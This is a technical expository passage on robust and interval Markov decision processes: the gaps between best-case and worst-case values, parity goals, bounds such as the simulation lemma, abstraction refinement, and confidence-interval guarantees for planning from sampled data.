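The robot's best first move is to the right, since moving down leaves it stuck in the bottom left corner. When it moves right, the force may still drag it into that corner, with probability 0.3 in the best case and 0.6 in the worst. It may also land in the bottom middle square, where the probability of moving back up to green can be as high as 0.6 or as low as 0.

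| Goal | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Visit green infinitely often and red only finitely often | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Visit red infinitely often only if green also recurs infinitely often | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The best-case value is 0.7 for all three goals, because the robot succeeds unless it falls into the bottom left corner. The worst-case values differ because the goals depend differently on the move up from the bottom middle square. If nature blocks this move, the robot reaches the target only if it lands on green at the first step, which has probability 0.1 in the worst case. The second goal, visiting green infinitely often, has a worst-case value of 0 because the robot cannot stay in the top row for ever, and nature can keep it in the bottom row once it drops there. The third goal allows the robot to stay on the white square for ever, so the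 robot succeeds whenever it avoids the red corner at the start, which has probability 0.4 in the worst case.

A lower bound of 0.001 on the move up would raise the first two worst-case values to 0.4. The robot could then move back and forth between the green and white squares forever, or go on to the target from green. The remaining gap of 0.3 would come entirely from the first move, where the size of the probabilities matters.

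In Dutreix and Coogan's original grid, the agent has no choice of actions. From the same starting square, the second goal has probability 0 in every model, and the third has a probability between 0.274 and 0.7. The transitions in the two studies are not identical, so the difference in probabilities does not measure exactly how much the choice of actions adds.

### When the goal needs memory

Some goals depend on more than the current state. For example, a robot may have to visit two rooms alternately, and an automaton can keep track of which room comes next. The usual method is to form the product of the MDP and the automaton, where each state combines a state of the system with a state of the automaton. The Rabin pairs or colours then refer to these combined states. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers the use of automata with interval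 models.

The product can change the meaning of the uncertainty, as Weininger and colleagues show in an appendix. Their example is a chain that visits $x$ at every other step. In between, it visits $y$ with probability $p$ and $z$ otherwise. The goal is for $y$ and $z to alternate forever, and a cooperative nature can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. If it has to fix $p$ once, each cycle succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. The probability of completing $n$ cycles is at most $4^{-n}$, so the best-case value is 0. If nature can choose again at each visit to $x$, it can alternate between $p=1$ and $p=0$, so the best-case value is 1.

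The product contains two copies of $x$, one for each stage of the cycle. An interval method chooses the probabilities for each copy separately and therefore returns 1, the value under dynamic choice. To get the static value, the planner would have to use the same probabilities for both copies, which brings back the harder problem of shared parameters. As with parameter lifting, the direction of the error is known, because the static values lie between the two values computed on the product.

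If the goal is a parity goal on the system's own states, static and dynamic choice give the same value. This is because the controller and nature both have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, and such a policy for nature is a single model. A single Rabin pair can always be written as such a parity goal, with colours 3, 2 and 1 as in the red and green example.

The two kinds of choice differ for some Rabin goals with several pairs, although Weininger and colleagues state that they agree for all Rabin goals. Suppose that in each round the controller passes through state $a$ or $b$, and nature then sends the run through $c$ or $d$, with any probabilities. The controller's goal is for exactly one of $a$ and $c$ to occur infinitely often, which takes two Rabin pairs to express. A dynamic nature can copy the controller by choosing $c$ after $a$ and $d$ after $b$. Then $a$ and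 $c$ either both occur infinitely often or both occur only finitely often, so the worst-case value is 0.

A static nature must choose one probability for $c$ and keep it. The controller can pass through $a$ until $c$ first appears and through $b$ from then on. If the probability of $c$ is 0, only $a$ occurs infinitely often. If it is positive, $c$ eventually appears and keeps occurring, while $a$ stops. The controller succeeds with probability 1 in both cases, so the worst-case value is 1. The published proof relies on both players having optimal policies without memory, but a player who opposes a Rabin goal may need memory.

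If the uncertainty set is not closed, the worst-case value in the three-state example can depend on whether nature fixes the probabilities once or can change them during the run. Suppose the planner knows only that the return probability from red is positive. Every fixed positive value leads to success with probability 1, so the static worst-case value is 1. A dynamic nature can use 0.001, then 0.0005, then 0.00025 and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.002, so a run that enters red has at most a 0.002 probability of ever leaving, and the probability of success is at most 0.501.

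### Exact worst-case values without listing the corners

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact worst-case value for parity goals without building the exponential game. The algorithm allows any sa-rectangular uncertainty set defined by a list of linear inequalities, with auxiliary variables if necessary, which includes intervals and $L_1$ balls. The paper uses the game to prove that the controller and nature each have an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory.

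The analysis begins with systems that have no controller, where the task is to find the sets of states in which nature can make the run fail. Nature can confine a run to any of its end components and make it visit every state there infinitely often. If the highest colour in a maximal end component is odd, nature can make the run fail anywhere in that component. If the highest colour is even, nature has to avoid the states of that colour, so the algorithm removes them and searches for smaller end components among the rest. It uses linear programmes to check whether nature can keep the run inside a set and to find which edges nature can use there.

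In the three-state example, the start state has colour 1, green has colour 2 and red has colour 3. If the return probability can be 0, red alone is a bad component. Green is also an end component, but it isn't bad because its colour is even and removing it leaves no states. If the return probability is at least 0.001, nature cannot confine the run to red, and there is no bad component.

The worst-case value is 1 minus the highest probability with which nature can reach a bad component. Asadi and colleagues compute it with a linear programme that treats the run as a flow. Let $x_s$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, and $f_{s,s'}$ the expected number of moves from $s$ to $s'$, before the outcome is certain. For a run that starts in $s_0$, the flow satisfies

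$$x_s=\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]+\sum_{s'}f_{s',s},\qquad \sum_{s'}f_{s,s'}=x_s,\qquad l(s,s')\,x_s\le f_{s,s'}\le u(s,s')\,x_s .$$

The first equation counts the arrivals at a state, including the start of the run, and the second requires a move after each visit. The inequalities express the interval bounds. If a run visits $s$ three times on average and a transition from $s$ has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the run uses this transition between 0.6 and 1.5 times on average. The transition probability is $f_{s,s'}/x_s$, but multiplying the bounds by $x_s$ keeps the constraints linear. The whole calculation takes polynomial time.

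With a controller, the algorithm uses policy iteration. It evaluates the current policy as above, then looks for actions with a better worst-case value one step ahead. This test alone can miss an improvement. Suppose state $s$ has colour 1 and state $t$ has colour 2. In $s$ the controller can stay or go to $t$, and $t$ always leads back to $s$. If the current policy is to stay, the run fails from both states, so both have value 0. Going to $t$ once and then following the old policy also has value 0. But a controller that goes to $t$ every time visits colour 2 infinitely often and succeeds with certainty.

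When no one-step improvement exists, the algorithm examines each group of states that share the same value below 1. It checks whether the controller, using only actions that do not lower the worst-case value, has a policy that succeeds with probability 1 as long as nature keeps the run inside the group. If so, switching to this policy is an improvement, because nature can leave the group only by giving the controller a higher value on average. The test comes from an earlier paper by the same research group, *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which determines when a controller can guarantee success with probability 1.

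Policy iteration always finds the exact value and needs only polynomial memory, but it could take exponentially many rounds. Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, since an optimal policy for the controller certifies a "yes" and one for nature certifies a "no". This problem is also at least as hard as the same question for stochastic parity games, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The best-case value is easier to compute, as is the worst-case value of a system without a controller.

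Asadi and colleagues compared their method with a program that builds the explicit game, giving each a time limit of 120 seconds. The uncertainty sets were $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls (an $L_\infty$ ball gives every probability an interval of the same width). The test problems were randomly generated MDPs and an inventory problem, in which the number of successors per action grew roughly as the square root of the number of states. The explicit-game program exceeded the time limit at a few hundred states, while their method solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states. On the largest instances that both could solve, their method was roughly 10 to 100 times faster.

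On Frozen Lake, the explicit game was instead about ten times faster and solved grids with more than 10,000 states. The number of corners explains the difference. With equal-width intervals that don't reach 0 or 1, an action with three successors has 6 corners, while one with twenty has 184,756. Building the explicit game is still the better choice for systems where each action has only a few outcomes.

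### Long-run average reward

The long-run average reward also depends only on the end components where a run settles, not on any finite part of the run. It can therefore change abruptly when nature can delete an edge. In the three-state example, suppose the controller earns 1 per step in green and nothing elsewhere. The worst-case average is 0.5 if the return probability can be 0, but 1 if it must be at least 0.001.

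Discounting hides this difference unless the discount factor is very close to 1. The table shows worst-case discounted values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the same scale as per-step averages.

| Criterion | Return probability can be 0 | Return probability at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $\gamma=0.9999$ | 0.50 | 0.92 |
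| Long-run average | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In 2007, Tewari and Bartlett linked the discounted and average-reward criteria for interval MDPs. They proved that, in both the best case and the worst case, a single policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and they gave algorithms that converge to the optimal average reward. Such algorithms may need very many steps when a run can stay in a state like red for a long time.

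In *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2024), Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues introduced the reduction to a finite stochastic game that Asadi and colleagues later used in their proof for parity goals.

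## When the two values coincide and how far apart they can be

In the three-state example, raising one lower bound from 0 to 0.001 closed a gap of 0.5. One condition describes exactly when the gap is 0, for any uncertainty set and any objective, provided that some policy attains the worst-case value. The two values are equal if and only if there are a policy $\pi^*$ and a number $c$ such that

$$V_M(\pi^*)=c\;\text{ for every } M\in\mathcal{M},\qquad V_M(\pi)\le c\;\text{ for every policy } \pi \text{ and every } M\in\mathcal{M}.$$

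In words, one policy earns the same in every model, and no policy does better in any model.

To prove this, suppose both values equal $c$, and let $\pi^*$ be a robust policy. It earns at least $c$ in every model, because $c$ is the worst-case value. No policy earns more than $c$ in any model, because $c$ is also the best-case value. So $\pi^*$ earns exactly $c$ in every model. Conversely, suppose $\pi^*$ earns $c$ in every model and no policy earns more in any model. Then the worst-case value is at least $c$ and the best-case value is at most $c$. The worst-case value cannot exceed the best-case value, so both equal $c$.

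The proviso matters because, when the controller can flip a coin any number of times before naming its bias, both values are 1 but no policy attains the worst-case value.

When the gap is 0, the planner knows the true optimum exactly, and a robust policy achieves it whichever model is true. An optimistic policy may still fall short of it. Suppose "steady" reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and "variable" with a probability $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7. The best-case and worst-case optimal values are both 0.7, and "variable" attains the best case when $p=0.7$, but it guarantees only 0.5. The tie-breaking rule of Givan, Leach and Dean, which compares lower ends when upper ends are equal, selects "steady".

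The best-case and worst-case values can differ even when every model has the same optimal value, as Grand-Clément's coin-toss example shows. In an interval MDP, however, the two values must be equal if every model has the same optimal value, because the best-case value is the optimal value of the optimistic model and the worst-case value is that of the pessimistic model.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

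Unknown transition probabilities cannot make the best-case and worst-case values differ if they apply only to states that the run cannot reach. For example, if a delivery robot starts on the ground floor and has no way upstairs, uncertainty about the upper floor does not affect either value. The two values can differ if the robot starts upstairs.

The best-case and worst-case values also coincide when the only uncertainty is about which of several equally good states comes next. Suppose a door leads to the left corridor with a probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.9 and otherwise to the right corridor, and the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.8 from either. The overall probability of reaching the goal is $0.8p+0.8(1-p)=0.8$ for every $p$.

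Finally, the two values can coincide because a known action is at least as good as the uncertain one throughout the latter's range. If "variable" succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.7, both values are 0.7. This interval is twice as wide as the original interval of 0.6 to 0.95, which produced a gap of 0.25. Interval width alone is therefore a poor predictor of the gap.

With discounting, a planner can test whether an interval MDP has a gap by solving just one of its models. If the resulting values satisfy both the optimistic and the robust Bellman equations, they are both the best-case and worst-case values from every starting state, because each equation has only one solution. If they fail either equation, some state has a positive gap.

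### Larger sets and larger gaps

Adding models to the uncertainty set can only raise the best-case value and lower the worst-case value. If $\mathcal{M}\subseteq\mathcal{M}'$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}'}V_M(\pi)\le\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}}V_M(\pi),\qquad \sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}V_M(\pi)\le\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}'}V_M(\pi),$$

and taking the supremum over policies preserves both inequalities. In the steady/variable example, widening the interval to [0.5, 0.98] raises the best-case value from 0.95 to 0.98 and leaves the worst-case value at 0.7. Narrowing it to [0.75, 0.85] gives values of 0.85 and 0.75.

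This is why a planner may replace a set that is hard to work with by a larger, simpler one, as parameter lifting does. The two values move apart, but the true optimum still lies between them. The robust policy achieves at least the lower value, so it falls short of that optimum by at most the gap between the two values.

### How large the gap can be under discounting

Suppose an interval MDP has rewards between 0 and $R$, and any two distributions allowed for the same state and action are at most $d$ apart in $L_1$ distance. The worst-case value is at least the optimistic policy's value in its worst model, so the gap between the best-case and worst-case values is at most the difference between that policy's values in its best and worst models.

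Let $g$ be the largest such difference over all states. In one step, the change of model moves at most $d/2$ of the probability from some successors to others. The values of two states differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$, so this costs at most $\tfrac d2\cdot\tfrac{R}{1-\gamma}$ before discounting. The values of the successors themselves differ between the models by at most $g$. Therefore

$$g\;\le\;\gamma\,\frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma g,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g\;\le\;\frac{\gamma dR}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

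In reinforcement learning this result is called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration. With $d=0.1$ and $R=1$, the bound is 4.5 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible value is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 495, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting. With $d=0.1$, the two models can send 5% of the runs to different states at each step. The classic proof adds another 5% every time, so after 40 steps it has counted twice as much misplaced probability as there is. But a run that has already diverged can't diverge again. After $t$ steps, the distributions over states in the two models still share at least $(1-d/2)^t$ of their probability. Only the rest can affect the reward, by at most $R$ per step, so

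$$g\;\le\;R\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac d2\big)^t\Big)\;=\;R\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}\right).$$

The table compares the two bounds for $d=0.1$ and $R=1$.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

A two-state example attains the new bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing after it fails, and it never recovers. In the interval MDP, a working machine keeps working with a probability between 0.95 and 1 at each step. At $\gamma=0.9$ the best-case value is 10 and the worst-case value is $1/(1-0.9\cdot0.95)\approx6.9$, so the gap is 3.1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the values are 100 and 16.8, so the gap is 83.2. The gap grows because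 the worst-case machine lasts 20 steps on average, which is longer than the planning horizon of about 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ but much shorter than the horizon of about 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

For any positive $d$, the tight bound approaches the whole range of values as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A small $d$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the best-case and worst-case values are close for undiscounted goals, where reducing the lower bound on a transition probability from 0.001 to 0 can completely change the worst-case value.

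### What a wrong estimate can cost

Suppose a planner ignores the uncertainty and computes an optimal policy for estimated probabilities. Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if the estimates are within $d$ of the true probabilities, this policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice Lobel and Parr's expression. The bound has a factor of 2 because the values computed from the estimates may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

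A one-step version of Mastin and Jaillet's tight example has a prize of 90 and a choice between options A and B. Under A, the true probability of the prize is 0.1, and the controller otherwise gets 10, so A is worth 18. The estimates assign that 0.1 probability to an outcome worth nothing, so A appears to be worth only 9. B is really worth 0, but its estimated probability of winning the prize is 0.1, so it also appears to be worth 9. If B has a tiny bonus, the planner chooses it and loses 18, although each estimate misplaces only a tenth of the probability. Mastin and Jaillet consider such cases unlikely in practice.

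With $d=0.1$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the policy planned for the estimates loses at most 6.2. A robust policy for the set of all models within 0.1 of the estimates loses at most 4.7. Two distributions in that set can be up to 0.2 apart, which limits the gap between the best-case and worst-case values to 4.7, and the robust policy's loss is no larger than that gap. Both figures are upper limits, so in a particular system the policy planned for the estimates may well do better than the robust one.

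### Merging similar states

Givan, Leach and Dean first used interval MDPs to shrink large models. A model with thirty yes-or-no variables, for instance, has more than a billion states. They group the states into blocks and treat each block as one state of a smaller model. Two states may share a block if their rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and, under every action, their total probabilities of moving to any given block also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If an action leads to some block with probability 0.60 from one state and 0.64 from another, the merged state gets the interval [0.60, 0.64].

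Their algorithm starts with blocks of states that have similar rewards. It splits any block that breaks the rule and stops when none does. With $\varepsilon=0$ it finds the unique smallest partition that preserves all values exactly. With a positive $\varepsilon$ it has to make arbitrary choices. If three groups of states move to a certain block with probabilities 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the middle group can join either neighbour, and the choice affects later splits. Deciding whether a partition of a given size exists is NP-complete. A larger $\varepsilon$ sometimes produces more blocks, but never more than the exact partition has.

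States in the same block behave differently, so the original MDP usually does not belong to the resulting uncertainty set. The two values still bracket its optimum. The transition distribution at each visit to a block lies within the intervals, but it may differ from one visit to the next because the actual state may differ. Weininger and colleagues mention this use as a reason to let the probabilities change between visits. Static and dynamic choice give the same values for interval MDPs under discounting, so these changes do not affect the bracket, and the robust policy earns at least the lower value in the original model.

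The width of the bracket depends on $\varepsilon$ and also on how many blocks an action can lead to. With ten blocks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, two distributions may be 0.1 apart, which allows a gap of 3.1 out of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ even if all merged states have equal rewards. Dean and colleagues reported substantial reductions in size, but only on "toy" problems, and they called their empirical results "of questionable value". *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also merges states into an interval model and proves upper and lower bounds on the original values.

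### Satisfied, violated and undecided

In verification, the question is often whether a value reaches a threshold, such as a probability of at least 0.8 of reaching the goal. The two values sort the states into three groups:

- **Satisfied:** the worst-case value is at least 0.8, so some policy meets the requirement in every model.
- **Violated:** the best-case value is below 0.8, so no policy meets it in any model.
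- **Undecided:** the worst-case value is below 0.8 and the best-case value is not.

A state with values of 0.79 and 0.81 needs further work, while a state with values of 0.3 and 0.7 does not, despite its larger gap.

This sorting is especially useful when the original system has continuous states, such as a temperature or a position. The analyst divides the range into cells and treats each cell as a state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on the exact starting point within the first cell, so the model gives it as an interval. Dutreix and Coogan point out that bounds on the probability of success help the analyst choose where to refine such models. The analyst can split only the undecided cells, compute new intervals and sort again.

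*Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) applies the same idea to families of policies for several agents. Its algorithm marks each family by whether all, none or only some of its policies satisfy a constraint, and splits the families in which only some do.

### Why finer cells may not close the gap

Refinement always narrows the bracket when each new uncertainty set lies inside the old one. Splitting cells may not narrow the bracket, because it changes the states and the intervals together, and the new model may allow behavior that the old one excluded. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with two timers. Timer $x$ expires at a random time between 3 and 4, and timer $y$ at a random time between 0 and 4. The true probability that $x$ expires first is 1/8.

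The abstraction records only which interval each time falls in, so in the best case $x$ can expire first whenever the two intervals share a point. If the analyst cuts the range of $y$ at 2, this happens when $y$ falls in [2, 4], and the computed probability is 1/2. If the cuts are at 1 and 3 instead, it happens when $y$ falls in [1, 3] or [3, 4], and the computed probability rises to 3/4. The paper suggests that keeping every old cut when adding new ones might prevent this increase. It conjectures, without proof, that the error vanishes as the intervals shrink.

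Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that one common way of building interval models can fail no matter how small the cells are. This method divides the states into cells and the random disturbance into pieces. For each piece, it computes which cells the system might reach from its current cell. The upper bound on the probability of reaching a cell is the total probability of all pieces that might lead there, and the lower bound includes only the pieces that certainly do.

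Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are $n$ equally likely pieces, and piece $i$ sends the system to cell $i$ or cell $i+1$, depending on details too fine for the model. No piece leads to a single cell with certainty, so the lower bound on each cell's probability is 0. Two pieces might lead to each inner cell, so its upper bound is $2/n$. The intervals don't record which piece leads where, so nature can put nearly all the probability on either the first or the last $n/2$ cells.

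A set-valued MDP keeps this information by assigning probability $1/n$ to each pair of cells $\{i,i+1\}$ and letting nature choose only within the pair.

| Number of pieces | Range with intervals | Range with sets of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) calls the extra distributions "spurious". It finds that some may remain even if the analyst adds bounds on the probabilities of whole groups of cells.

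Gracia and Lahijanian prove that refinement closes the gap if the Wasserstein distance between any two distributions allowed for the same state and action shrinks to 0. In the simplified case, the $L_1$ distance does not shrink, because nature can put all the probability on even-numbered cells or all of it on odd-numbered ones, and these distributions are as far apart in $L_1$ distance as any two can be. But turning one into the other requires moving probability by at most one cell, so the Wasserstein distance shrinks with the cells.

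They tested both kinds of model on a temperature controller that had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps and keep it between 19 and 22 throughout. The program was meant to refine the model until the largest gap was below a chosen tolerance. With set-valued MDPs, eight rounds of refinement reduced the gap in the probability of success to within 2%, by which point the model had 1,280 cells. With interval MDPs, refinement did not improve the result. The results were similar for a two-dimensional model of a cart.

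The negative result applies to this way of computing the intervals. For some systems, such as those with linear dynamics or additive Gaussian noise, other methods find the tightest possible interval for every pair of cells, and the gap they leave vanishes with refinement.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

The gap can also determine how much data to collect. In statistical model checking, an analyst samples an MDP with unknown probabilities, builds an interval MDP from confidence intervals and computes both values. If the values are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the analyst stops and reports a number between them. Otherwise the analyst collects more samples and repeats the computation.

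Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a flaw in most existing versions of this loop. A 95% confidence interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true probability if the sample size is fixed in advance. But the loop checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks precise enough, so the chance of error accumulates. They compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". In the extreme case, a stopping rule that depends on the data can return an interval that misses the true value with probability 1.

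One earlier method avoids the flaw by dividing the permitted error among the checks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. But each later check needs a higher confidence level and therefore more samples. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are streams of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check after every sample without dividing the error among the checks. The analyst can also keep the intersection of all the intervals so far, which makes the uncertainty sets nested, so the gap can never grow.

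On average, their tool needed one fiftieth as many samples as earlier tools, partly because it updates the bounds locally during sampling instead of building an interval MDP for the whole system. The tool assumes that the analyst knows which transitions are possible. Without that knowledge, or at least a positive lower bound on every nonzero probability, no finite number of samples can guarantee a narrow bracket for an undiscounted goal, because an unseen transition might still exist.

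## What the worst-case policy guarantees

Let $w$ be the worst-case value of an uncertainty set $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\pi_{\text{rob}}$ be a robust policy. Then, for any model $M_0$,

$$M_0\in\mathcal{M}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_{M_0}(\pi_{\text{rob}})\;\ge\;w .$$

If the true model is in the set, the robust policy earns at least the worst-case value $w$, because $w$ is the infimum of this policy's value over the set. The planner doesn't have to identify the true model or say how likely each model is.

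Every policy has a floor, which is its value in its own worst model, and the robust policy is the one with the highest floor. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses such floors to certify policies from any source, including reinforcement learning.

A designer can rely on an optimistic policy's best-case value only by building the model that produces it. In the steady/variable example, the optimistic policy has a best-case value of 0.95 but a worst-case value of 0.6. Real parts also have tolerances, so a buyer may only be sure that the new part gives a $p$ between 0.92 and 0.96. The policy "variable" then guarantees 0.92, so even a design problem may end with a worst-case calculation over a smaller set.

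### Earning the premise from data

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong when an analysis uses a single estimated model instead of a set of plausible ones. A model of sepsis treatment, learned from data, implies that a different dose at one step would have prevented an adverse outcome. But in other models that the same data support, the patient suffers the outcome whatever the dose at that step. A guarantee has to cover those models too, and the usual way to include them is to put a confidence interval around each estimated probability.

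Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. After $N$ trials, the interval that extends

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

on either side of the observed frequency contains the true probability with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$ and $h\approx0.043$. If "variable" reaches the goal in 775 of the 1,000 trials, its interval is 0.732 to 0.818. The lower end is above 0.7, so the robust policy now takes "variable" and guarantees 0.732. The original interval, from 0.6 to 0.95, is about as wide as 60 trials would give.

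When a model has many unknown probabilities, their confidence intervals need a correction. With 1,000 separate 95% intervals, as many as 50 could miss on average, and one miss is enough to put the true model outside the set. Giving each of $n$ intervals an error rate of $\delta/n$ limits the chance that at least one misses to the sum of the error rates, $\delta$, even if the misses are related. The intervals widen slowly because their width depends on $n$ only through a logarithm. With 1,000 trials per action, the half-width rises from 0.043 for one unknown probability to 0.073 for a thousand and 0.094 for a million.

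*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes the same construction, but its printed formula divides the half-width, instead of the error rate, by the number of transitions. Taken literally, this would make the intervals narrower as the model grows.

The guarantee on the policy now follows in one line:

$$\Pr\big(V_{M_0}(\pi_{\text{rob}})\ge w\big)\;\ge\;\Pr\big(M_0\in\mathcal{M}\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

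Here the true model $M_0$ is fixed. The data are random, and so are the set, the policy and $w$, which the planner computes from the data. Researchers call this a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. It needs no further correction for choosing the policy after seeing the data, because when the set contains the true model, the floors of all policies are valid at once. By contrast, a planner who tries many policies on one data set and reports the best average will usually overstate that policy's value.

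In the example, the planner can say with 95% confidence that "variable" reaches the goal with probability at least 0.732 on each run of the machine. The 95% means that if many planners each gathered fresh data and followed this procedure, at least 95% of them would get a correct lower bound.

Small departures from the recipe weaken the guarantee. The planner has to fix the number of trials in advance or use confidence sequences, as Kueffner and colleagues do. Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Suilen and colleagues centre theirs on estimates that include a prior guess. With Suilen and colleagues' prior, 900 successes in 1,000 trials of an action with two outcomes give an estimate of 0.893 instead of 0.9. The stated confidence is then not exact unless the planner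 widens the interval by this difference.

### Valid floors that are too low to use

If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the set certainly contains the true model, but the floor may well be 0. Narrower intervals can also give a useless floor when a task has many steps. Suppose a robot must cross 50 sections of corridor, and engineers have tested each section 1,000 times without a failure. The table shows what they can guarantee with 95% confidence.

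| Method | Lower bound for one section | Guarantee for all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each section separately | 0.938 | 0.04 |
| Clopper–Pearson, each section separately | 0.992 | 0.68 |
| Clopper–Pearson, all 50,000 trials pooled | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less than those near 1/2. This is a serious weakness in safety work, where failures should be rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, which is also designed for binomial data. If an action fails in 5 of 1,000 trials, Hoeffding's interval for the failure probability is 0 to 0.048, while Wilson's, with a correction for small counts, is 0.0018 to 0.0123.

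Pooling counts is legitimate only if the planner knows that all the sections share one probability. Schnitzer and colleagues pool counts when the same parameter governs several transitions. If the guaranteed minimum is still too low with the best available intervals, the planner needs more data or a less cautious criterion.

### A drone in turbulence

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) compares robust plans for a simulated drone with nominal plans, which are computed as if the estimated probabilities were exact. The drone has to reach a goal area within 64 time steps without entering any unsafe region. The planner has an exact model of the drone's mechanics but only samples of the turbulence.

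The planning program divided the possible positions and velocities into 25,515 regions and estimated the probabilities of moving between them using 25 to 12,800 samples. One version of the model used the observed frequencies, and the other used intervals around them. The researchers then simulated 10,000 flights with each controller.

The nominal controllers succeeded much less often than their models predicted. The robust controllers met or exceeded their guarantees at every sample size, and with 3,200 or more samples the guarantee reached the required probability of 0.75. This is good evidence that the intervals are wide enough in practice, but it does not test the joint guarantee. The drone experiment allowed an error rate of 0.01 for each interval, and across the model's many intervals these rates sum to far more than 1.

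In a second test, one satellite had to dock with another while avoiding a third. This time the researchers did apply the full correction, and an overall confidence of 95% required an error rate of about 8 in a billion for each interval. The robust controller's guaranteed success rate was 56%, and it succeeded in 74% of simulations.

Suilen and colleagues found a similar pattern on several small benchmarks. In one, a player starts with 10 coins and can bet some of them in each of six rounds, with a 0.2 probability of winning each bet. The best policy is never to bet. Planning with point estimates sometimes led the player to bet, and the planner needed almost 10,000 recorded games to recover fully. Planning with interval models did not lead the player to bet.

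If early luck suggests a winning probability of 0.55, the estimated average return from staking all 10 coins in a single round is 11 coins, but the true average is 4. A robust planner keeps the 10 coins if its interval includes probabilities below 1/2. Across the benchmarks, point estimates often predicted higher returns than the policy achieved, while interval models usually, but not always, predicted lower ones.

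### When conditions change from day to day

The intervals assume independent trials. Suppose an engineer flies a drone 100 times on each of ten days, and whether the flights succeed depends largely on that day's wind. In the extreme case where all flights on the same day have the same result, the 1,000 flights provide only as much information as ten independent trials. The correct half-width is then 0.43 instead of 0.043.

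Schnitzer and colleagues treat each set of conditions as a separate environment, drawn from an unknown distribution. Their drone model has 4,096 states and 15 parameters that represent the conditions. They sampled 600 environments, using half to train a policy and half to test it. The program had no access to the true transition probabilities and worked only from recorded runs, up to a million in each environment. For each of the 300 test environments, it built an interval MDP from these runs and used it to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance.

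The lowest of these floors was 0.71. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude, with 99% confidence, that the policy would do worse than 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new environments. If the policy's value in each environment were known exactly, the limit would be 1.5%, because if more than 1.5% of all environments were worse than the worst in the sample, 300 random draws would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. The published figure is higher because the values are estimates.

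The policy fell below 0.71 in only 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. The experiment did not compare it with a nominal policy, so it tests the guarantee but not the benefit of robust planning.

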